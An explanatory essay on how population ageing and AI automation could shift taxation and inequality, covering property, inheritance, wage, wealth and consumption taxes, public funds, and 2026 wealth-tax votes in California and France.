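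Property taxes are hard on people who own a valuable house but have a small income. A 1% tax on a house worth 600,000 takes 8% of a salary of 75,000 but 24% of a pension of 25,000. In 1978 Californians passed Proposition 13, which set the general rate at 1% and limited the yearly rise in a home's taxable value to 2% until someone sells it. The owner of a house that cost 100,000 forty years ago pays about 2,200 a year, whereas someone who buys the identical house next door for a million pays 10,000. This protects old people from losing their homes, but it also protects rich owners, and young buyers pay more of the total.

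Ageing does not rule out inheritance taxes, at least when a government badly needs revenue. Japan, with the oldest population of any large country, increased its inheritance tax in 2015 by raising the top rate to 55% and cutting the tax-free allowance by 40%. Still, an older electorate might be expected to oppose these taxes, since it includes more people about to leave or receive an estate, and Australia, Sweden and Norway have abolished theirs.

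Older people tend to favour taxes on labour over taxes on capital, which may matter more for inequality than the other preferences the EBRD describes. Taxing labour rather than capital suits retired people because they live partly off assets and earn little or no pay.

### From young to old or from rich to poor

Redistribution from workers to pensioners can make incomes less equal. In the table, two workers and two pensioners start with the same spread of incomes. Each policy transfers 8 in total.

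| Policy | Poor worker | Rich worker | Poor pensioner | Rich pensioner | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 10% tax on workers, equal rise in pensions | 18 | 54 | 24 | 64 | 0.26 |
| 10% tax on workers, pensions rise in proportion to income | 18 | 54 | 22 | 66 | 0.28 |
| Tax on both rich people, payments to both poor people | 24 | 56 | 24 | 56 | 0.20 |

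Pensions reduce inequality when the old would otherwise be much poorer than workers, as they were in most countries before state pensions existed. Where many pensioners own their homes and have savings, a larger pension for everyone is a poorly targeted way to help the poor. Yearly figures also exaggerate the effect in both directions, because people who contribute now will draw pensions later. The lifetime effect depends on whether a generation gets back as much as it paid and whether the poor live long enough to collect their pensions.

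### How war justified taxing the rich

Between 1914 and the 1970s, wealth in western Europe became far less concentrated, and scarce labour was probably not the main reason. Piketty attributes much of this to lost capital. Bombs destroyed buildings, revolutions wiped out foreign investments, and inflation sharply reduced the value of government bonds. If prices rise fivefold, a bond worth 10,000 buys only what 2,000 bought before. Steep taxes on income and inheritance then kept large fortunes from recovering.

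Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage try to explain these taxes in *Taxing the Rich* (2016), a history of twenty countries over two centuries. They argue that democracies tax the rich heavily when people believe that the state has favoured the rich and owes everyone else compensation, and that high inequality and votes for the poor are not enough on their own. Mass conscription made the case for compensation very strong. Poor men risked their lives in the trenches while owners of capital stayed at home and profited from war production, so campaigners demanded that governments conscript wealth as well as men.

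The top rate of American income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Countries that stayed out of the First World War raised theirs much less. In earlier work on inheritance taxes in 19 countries, Scheve and Stasavage found that extending the vote had little effect on top rates, while mobilising a mass army had a large effect. This finding seriously challenges the Meltzer-Richard model, in which giving poorer people the vote should be enough to raise taxes.

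Wartime governments also needed money, and after 1917 many feared revolution. But the need for money cannot be the whole explanation, because early modern states had paid for expensive wars largely with taxes that fell hardest on the poor.

### Does ageing create a similar claim?

Higher payroll taxes are a sacrifice too, but they pay for the pensions of old people of every class, including the workers' own parents. Workers who resent these taxes have a complaint against the older generation more than against the rich. They would have a better case against the rich if taxes on wages covered most of the cost of ageing while owners of houses and shares paid little, even though ageing may have helped to raise the prices of those assets.

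People who give up jobs to care for their parents could make a stronger claim, because they do unpaid work that the state would otherwise have to fund. However, caring happens in private and at different times for different families. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some politicians argued that society owed a debt to nurses and shop workers who had risked infection while office staff worked at home, but few lasting taxes on the rich followed.

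Rearmament could revive the original argument. The EBRD reports that people over 65 are more likely than the young to support higher military spending, although the young would do the fighting. If an ageing country drafted its few young people to defend property that mostly belongs to the old, a demand for compensation would be understandable. But Scheve and Stasavage think the era of mass armies depended on technology. Railways made it possible to supply armies of millions, and precision weapons later made such numbers less useful. Autonomous weapons would further reduce the need for soldiers.

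### When states and owners need fewer people

AI could weaken citizens' bargaining position in politics as well as at work. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and markets have served people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need staff and customers. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, ordinary people can lose influence without anyone seizing power. Companies that gain from automation can also use their profits to lobby for rules that favour further automation.

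Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike that stops half of all work costs it 40% of its revenue. If AI reduces the share from wages to 20%, the same strike costs it 10%. Even medieval lords who coerced their serfs needed them alive and working, but an owner who needs no workers has no economic reason to look after them.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare this with oil wealth in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Rulers who can live off oil have less reason to educate their people or listen to them, because the revenue does not depend on a productive population. Drago and Laine fear that AI could put every government in this position. They discuss Norway, which became rich from oil and stayed equal and democratic. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil, so they want countries to strengthen theirs and spread control of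 AI widely before workers lose their economic importance.

One reply is that the right to vote does not depend on being useful to an employer. Pensioners are the best example, since they do little paid work and few could strike effectively, yet they receive some of the largest transfers in every rich country. But workers support pensions because they expect to draw one, and most pensioners can say that they paid for theirs. People who had never had a job because of AI could not say that, and owners of AI would not expect to need the same help.

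The law also gives people some protection. Owners rely on courts to enforce their property rights, so they have a reason to keep the legal system working. But a legal system can protect shares and contracts well while giving people without property almost nothing.

Production need not collapse if workers have little to spend, so companies' need for customers is the weakest reason to expect workers to be protected. If wages fell from 60% of national income to 10%, companies would lose most of the spending that came from wages. But owners would then have 90% of the income and could spend it on mansions, rockets or more data centres, and production would shift towards what they want. Votes are therefore the main safeguard, and they are most effective if people use them while governments still depend on workers.

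### Ways to share the income from capital

The table compares how much revenue different policies would raise in a country with a national income of 100 and private wealth of 600. Wealth earns 5% a year, so owners receive 30 and workers 70. The second revenue column assumes that capital's share doubles to 60 while the return stays at 5%, so wealth doubles too. Household spending is 75 in both cases. The figures ignore avoidance, which the last column describes.

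| Policy | Revenue now | Revenue if capital's share doubles | Common ways to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% tax on wages | 7 | 4 | Replacing staff with machines |
| 10% tax on capital income | 3 | 6 | Not selling assets, moving profits abroad |
| 2% yearly tax on the richest, who own a quarter of all wealth | 3 | 6 | Leaving the country, undervaluing private companies |
| 30% inheritance tax on half of all inherited wealth | 2.2 | 4.3 | Early gifts, trusts, exemptions for family firms |
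| 5% tax on household spending | 3.8 | 3.8 | Spending abroad, buying through a company |
| Public fund that owns a tenth of all wealth | 3 | 6 | Keeping the most profitable companies out of its reach |

A tax on wages raises less revenue when the workforce shrinks or AI lowers pay. It also encourages automation. Suppose a worker takes home 25,000 and costs the employer 30,000 including payroll tax, while a machine that does the same job costs 28,000. The tax leads the employer to buy the machine, even though it costs 3,000 more than the worker is paid. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argued that the American tax system was biased in this way and that the bias had grown in recent years.

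Taxes on wealth and on capital income affect owners differently. A wealth tax of 2% takes 40% of the return from someone who earns 5% on their wealth, but only 10% from someone who earns 20%. A tax on capital income takes the same proportion from both, provided they receive the income. Many billionaires do not, because they hold shares that rise in value and never sell them. A wealth tax covers these gains, but it requires valuing unlisted companies every year.

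Inheritance taxes avoid the yearly valuation that an annual wealth tax requires, and they affect the heirs more than the person who built the fortune. The OECD calculated in 2021 that they brought in only about 0.5% of tax revenue in the member countries that had them.

A new tax on spending also reaches old fortunes, but only when their owners spend them. It is harder to escape by moving assets abroad. Its weakness as a way to reduce inequality is that it takes a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich, who save much of theirs, unless the government returns the money to the poor. It also shifts some of the cost of ageing to retired people, who no longer pay payroll tax but still spend.

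With a public fund, the state instead owns shares and receives dividends like any other shareholder. Norway built its fund from oil revenue, and the government aims to spend about 3% of the fund's value a year. A country without oil has to buy the shares with taxes or debt, or take them from companies by law. In the example, a fund that yields 3 a year costs 60, more than half of a year's national income. The fund also gives politicians influence over companies and a large sum to spend before an election.

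Individual accounts give each person assets that politicians cannot easily take back, but they can widen wealth gaps if families add to them. Under a law passed in 2025, the American government puts 1,000 dollars into an investment account for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028, and families may add up to 5,000 dollars a year. At a 5% return, the government's deposit alone grows to about 2,400 dollars in 18 years. A family that contributes the maximum every year accumulates about 140,000 dollars more.

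Cash payments spread money without requiring anyone to save it. In the village of five households with incomes from 10 to 100, an equal payment of a tenth of the average income would be 4, which would add 40% to the lowest income and 4% to the highest. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually $1,000 to $2,000 in recent years. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, derive the conditions under which all national income would eventually go to owners of capital, and favour a tax-funded basic income as the remedy. But a future legislature could cut such payments, while people who own shares would still have their shares.

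### Taxing capital after full automation

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, make the most ambitious case for taxing capital. They think Piketty was wrong to claim that the rich accumulating wealth has by itself kept increasing inequality, since extra capital also raised wages and lowered returns. If AI and robots can do all work, extra capital will no longer have these effects, because machines will remain useful however few people there are to operate them.

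Income would then be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini index at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The index for income may end up even higher than 0.75, because poorer families hold most of their wealth in ordinary houses, which contribute nothing to an automated economy. The index for ownership of listed shares is above 0.9.

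The gap would also keep growing if rich people saved more or earned higher returns. Suppose one family has ten times as much wealth as another and earns 8% a year while the other earns 5%. If both reinvest everything, the richer family will have 41 times as much after fifty years. A yearly tax of 2.8% on the richer family's wealth would keep the ratio at ten. Since capital can move between countries, Trammell and Patel conclude that a global and highly progressive tax on capital or its income would be "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality.

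Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both that labour's share will disappear and that this tax is needed. He separates several questions that the argument combines, including how quickly equipment wears out, who bears the cost of a tax and whether countries can coordinate. Who bears the cost matters most today. If a tax on capital discourages investment, workers have fewer machines and earn less, so they bear part of the tax. After full automation they would have little pay to lose, but lower investment could still reduce the income available to share. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. An important one here is that today's shareholders, or any humans, would still control their property generations after machines had taken over all work.

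Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood propose a different order of priorities in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025). As AI replaces labour, they recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes for as long as people still consume most of what the economy produces, because these taxes do not penalise investment as taxes on capital do. Later, AI systems might use most output themselves, to build more computers and power plants. Taxes on human consumption would then miss most of the economy, and governments would have to tax the AI systems directly.

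Korinek and Lockwood compare that problem to harvesting a forest or a fishery. Suppose automated capital of 100 grows by 10% a year before tax. A tax of 8% of the stock raises 8 in the first year, twice as much as a tax of 4%. But the higher tax slows the stock's growth, so after 18 years the lower tax raises more each year. The best rate depends on how much people value income now compared with later. Older voters may be less willing to wait 18 years, and people who have lost their jobs may be unable to.

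The choice between Trammell and Patel's tax and a consumption tax depends partly on why inequality matters. A consumption tax can finance a decent income for everyone while leaving huge fortunes intact, so it does too little if the concern is that the rich use their fortunes to buy political power.

### Wealth taxes in California and France

In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than a billion dollars, mostly to pay for health care. Voters rejected it, with 52% against, according to *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets. Only another popular vote can overturn the ban. Billionaires had put Proposition 42 on the ballot to counter the tax, according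 to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026).

The tax's opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as its supporters (Hwang 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). That spending may have decided such a close vote, but the opponents also had a serious argument. California depends heavily on income tax from rich residents, so if enough billionaires had left, the state could have lost more in later income tax than the one-time tax would have raised. The Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, also opposed the measure and warned that it was a bad financial deal for the state. The health workers' union behind the proposal plans to try again in 2028.

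Voters were more willing to tax high incomes. Californians indefinitely extended a higher tax rate on individual incomes above $371,000. Washington state voters kept a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado adopted higher rates for higher incomes, up to 8.4% on income over $1 million. These results suggest that income taxes are easier to pass than wealth taxes, but they do not prove that voters object to wealth taxes as such, because opponents spent far less against these measures. Income taxes would raise more as profits and dividends grow, but they would still miss fortunes whose owners never sell their assets.

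In France, the left has campaigned for a minimum tax designed by the economist Gabriel Zucman. People with more than 100 million euros would have to pay total taxes of at least 2% of their wealth each year. Someone with a billion euros who already paid 5 million in other taxes would owe another 15 million. Zucman estimated that the tax would raise about 20 billion euros a year, while a group of other French economists expected about 5 billion, largely because they thought more of the rich would avoid it.

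On 16 October 2026 the National Assembly rejected the Zucman tax and a proposal to restore the general wealth tax that France abolished in 2018 (MoneyVox, *Budget 2027 : le retour de l'ISF et la taxe Zucman*, 2026). On 4 November it rejected the entire revenue part of the 2027 budget by 458 votes to none (Chauvin, *Rejet historique à l'Assemblée*, 2026). The Senate, where the right and centre have a majority, then rejected both wealth taxes again (Jacquot, *Budget 2027 : le Sénat écarte à nouveau la taxe Zucman*, 2026).
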